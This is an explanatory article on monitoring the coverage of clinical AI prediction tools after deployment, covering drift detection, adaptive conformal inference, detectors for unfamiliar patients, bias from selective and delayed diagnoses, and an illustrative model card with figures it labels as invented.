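Tests on the model's outputs can detect subtler changes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated this kind of monitoring with the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. They compared the model's outputs between periods, without using patient outcomes. A single comparison between the pandemic and earlier years found no shift, but a moving 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The method also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood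 tests, after which the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients, so the study doesn't show whether such alarms coincide with a loss of coverage.

Label-free monitoring can fail completely. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model whose precision (positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A detector that used the true outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but never did when they arrived a month late. The missed alarm was largely due to the simulation's design, since a month took up 18 of its 20 steps. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection also depends heavily on the number of images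 and the features of the patients.

In Britain, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested label-free monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. They used old X-rays to simulate live use. The system tracked three things:

- **Unusual images.** It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at the first site, mostly for problems such as poor positioning. The threshold was close to the top 10% of the same images, so a figure of about 9% is no evidence of a change.
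- **The rate of positive findings.** It raised alarms for three findings from one product and one from the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm in each direction and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.
- **Agreement between readers and the AI.** At the second site, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. This could mean growing automation bias or justified trust, and the study could not distinguish them without true diagnoses.

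The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second site's data, so they could report the first two measures for only one trust. A hospital that may need months to confirm a diagnosis has to keep each prediction set at least that long to check whether it included the correct diagnosis.

Cost figures are scarce. Luis, who works for the company that makes the platform, and colleagues leave costs and staffing to future studies. Boussina and colleagues give no budget for their work at UC San Diego, but they report that early planning began two to three years before launch and detailed preparation about six months before. Their live system, COMPOSER, has a dashboard that compares the median of each input with its normal range, and the team checks sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. By the time of the report, neither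 measure had fallen far enough to trigger retraining. This monitoring is a good example for other hospitals to follow, although COMPOSER produces alerts, so the team had no coverage to measure.

### Adjusting the threshold after every patient

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a tool can adjust itself after each confirmed diagnosis. Gibbs and Candès introduced this method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. The rule is

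α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the rate the tool uses for patient t, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The term err(t) is 1 if the set for patient t missed the true diagnosis and 0 if it didn't.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine successes cancel out, so the rule steers the tool towards a miss rate of 10%. Adding up the updates over T patients gives

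share of misses − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

α(t) cannot fall far below zero, because the tool lists every diagnosis when α(t) is negative and so cannot miss. If α(1) is 0.1, the miss rate over the first 1,000 patients is therefore at most about 11.1%, even if the patients change in the worst possible way. This bound does not require exchangeability or a good model.

The guarantee is so general because it concerns average coverage over time and ensures little for any one patient. Coverage of 95% in three seasons and 75% in winter averages 90%, which satisfies the guarantee even though the tool misses the correct diagnosis for a quarter of winter patients. After 12 misses in a row, the tool would list every diagnosis for the next patient, but that doesn't help the previous 12. All patients also share one α(t), so good results in a large group can offset repeated misses in a small one.

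Delayed outcomes weaken even the long-run guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each outcome arrives τ steps late, the rule in effect becomes τ separate sequences that take turns. With a delay of ten patients, each sequence gets only 100 updates from 1,000 patients. By the calculation above, the miss rate could then reach about 21%. With a delay of 100 patients, there is no useful limit on the miss rate over the first 1,000. El Halabi and Brandt tested the method on simulated time series in which every outcome arrives after the same delay, which is rare in hospital data.

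Monitoring is also harder if the model itself keeps learning. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that the monitor's scores can then depend on one another, which violates the exchangeability assumption behind its alarm.

### A separate detector for unfamiliar patients

A prediction set often gives no warning that a patient is unlike anyone in the calibration data, so some systems check for this first. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, COMPOSER, which compares each new patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data fit neither group well enough, the system reports "indeterminate" instead of a risk. This check uses conformal prediction, but it does not guarantee the coverage of a diagnosis.

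The researchers tested COMPOSER on over 6 million prediction windows from two US health systems. The detector rejected about 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. Each patient has many windows, so sepsis can still be detected when one is rejected. In the median cohort, the detector rejected every septic window for 1.1% of patients with sepsis. COMPOSER also gave 77–85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, but it differed from them in other ways, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the detector. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that keeps the detector and adds a language model for cases with an uncertain risk score.

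A detector wrongly flags some ordinary patients and misses some unfamiliar ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of them and 5% of the others. It flags 16 unfamiliar patients and 49 ordinary ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are false, and four unfamiliar patients still receive a prediction set. The COMPOSER figures do not measure either error, because nobody determined which patients were actually unfamiliar.

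The detector also changes which patients the coverage figure applies to. The hospital has to pass the calibration patients through the same filter and report coverage among those the detector accepts. It needs a plan for the patients the detector rejects, since clinicians may treat patients less well when a tool abstains. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how users should handle an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest using the weekly or monthly rate of flags to decide when to review the model, which is useful even if many individual flags are wrong.

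### Late and selective diagnoses

The most serious obstacle to checking coverage is that hospitals do not learn every patient's diagnosis, and those they do learn are not a random sample. A patient whose prediction set contains only "naevus" will probably not have a biopsy. If the lesion is a melanoma, the miss stays out of the data until a doctor diagnoses it later, perhaps at another hospital.

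Suppose a tool covers 900 of 1,000 patients. The hospital learns the true diagnosis for 80% of the patients the tool covered and 20% of those the tool missed. Its records then show 720 successes and 20 misses, so coverage appears to be 97% instead of 90%. At the same follow-up rates, a tool with a true coverage of 70% would appear to cover 90% of patients.

This bias can make an adaptive threshold unsafe. If the tool updates only when a diagnosis arrives, it keeps shrinking its sets until 10% of the recorded results are misses. With the return rates above, true coverage would by then have fallen to 69%. Recalibrating on the same incomplete records would have a similar effect.

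*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026), a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), shows how different untested patients can be. Its three models were trained on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. Their AUROC among tested patients was 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUROC for death and other major cardiac events within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

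Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A doctor rarely sends someone with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation unless something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG may therefore be associated with higher risk, and the model learns a pattern that doesn't hold for untested patients. The two groups had different outcome measures, so the figures are not directly comparable. But models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still reached 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

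Selection bias can affect a conformal tool before installation, when the tool is calibrated only on patients whom doctors chose to test. If the local check is limited to the same kind of patients, coverage can be 90% in both datasets but too low among patients who weren't tested.

Treatment also distorts measured coverage. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, the tool's prediction set for each is "sepsis" alone, and prompt antibiotics prevent the disease. These patients are recorded as not having sepsis, so the tool's success lowers measured coverage by three percentage points. An alert can also raise measured coverage. At UC San Diego, the definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, along with worsening organ function. An alert that prompts the culture and the antibiotics makes a patient more likely to meet that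 definition, in which case the prediction counts as correct.

After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes may have contributed, but a tool that predicted deaths in those departments would have seemed to become less accurate. Coverage is harder to check for cardiac arrest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered well.

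A hospital can at least show how much the missing diagnoses could change its coverage estimate. In the first example, 260 of the 1,000 diagnoses are missing. Coverage was 72% if the tool missed all of those patients and 98% if it covered them all. This range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only the 97% coverage among patients with known diagnoses.

The best remedy is to follow up a random sample of the 260 patients. If the hospital samples 65, it should find about 45 covered and 20 missed. Each sampled patient stands for four, which gives 180 covered and 80 missed. Adding the 720 covered and 20 missed already on record brings the estimate back to 900 covered out of 1,000. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a similar audit, in which radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. For skin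 lesions, the hospital could photograph harmless-looking moles again after a few months, since biopsies would be hard to justify.

Other remedies have larger drawbacks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) discusses withholding the tool's advice for some patients to see their outcomes without it, which may be unethical if the tool works. It also describes using a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, which reduces delay but repeats any mistakes the radiologists made and may add new ones.

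If a hospital can follow up only a few patients, it should start with those the tool would clear without human review. Marginal coverage cannot show which patients with a true event would be cleared this way. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines this using records of lung cancer patients.

### A model coverage statement

In its draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers summarise an AI device in a model card, a short description of its characteristics, performance and limitations. The example below shows how a card could present a coverage claim for a skin-lesion tool with a 90% target. The figures are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

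| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults referred to one dermatology clinic; one lesion each; one camera model |
| Calibration | 600 patients, July to December 2025; same threshold since |
| Coverage check | 1,000 other patients, January to June 2026; diagnosis from biopsy or three-month follow-up |
| Missing diagnoses | 90 further patients; coverage would be 83% if the tool missed them all |
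| Overall coverage | 90.5% (88.5–92.2%) |
| Coverage by diagnosis | Naevus: 92% of 800 (90–94%); keratosis: 84% of 140 (77–89%); melanoma: 85% of 60 (74–92%) |
| Coverage by group | Aged 80 or over: 88% of 120 (81–93%); two darkest skin types: 82% of 50 (69–90%) |
| Set sizes | One label: 520 patients; two: 400; three: 80; none: 0 |
| Errors in one-label sets | 47 of 520, or 9.0% (6.9–11.8%) |
| Melanomas with only "naevus" in the set | 7 of 60 |
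| Last check | 15 October 2026; next due April 2027, or after any change of camera, model or referral rules |

A dermatologist whose patient gets "naevus" as the only label can see from these results that one-label answers were wrong about one time in 11, and that seven of the 60 people with melanoma got the same answer.
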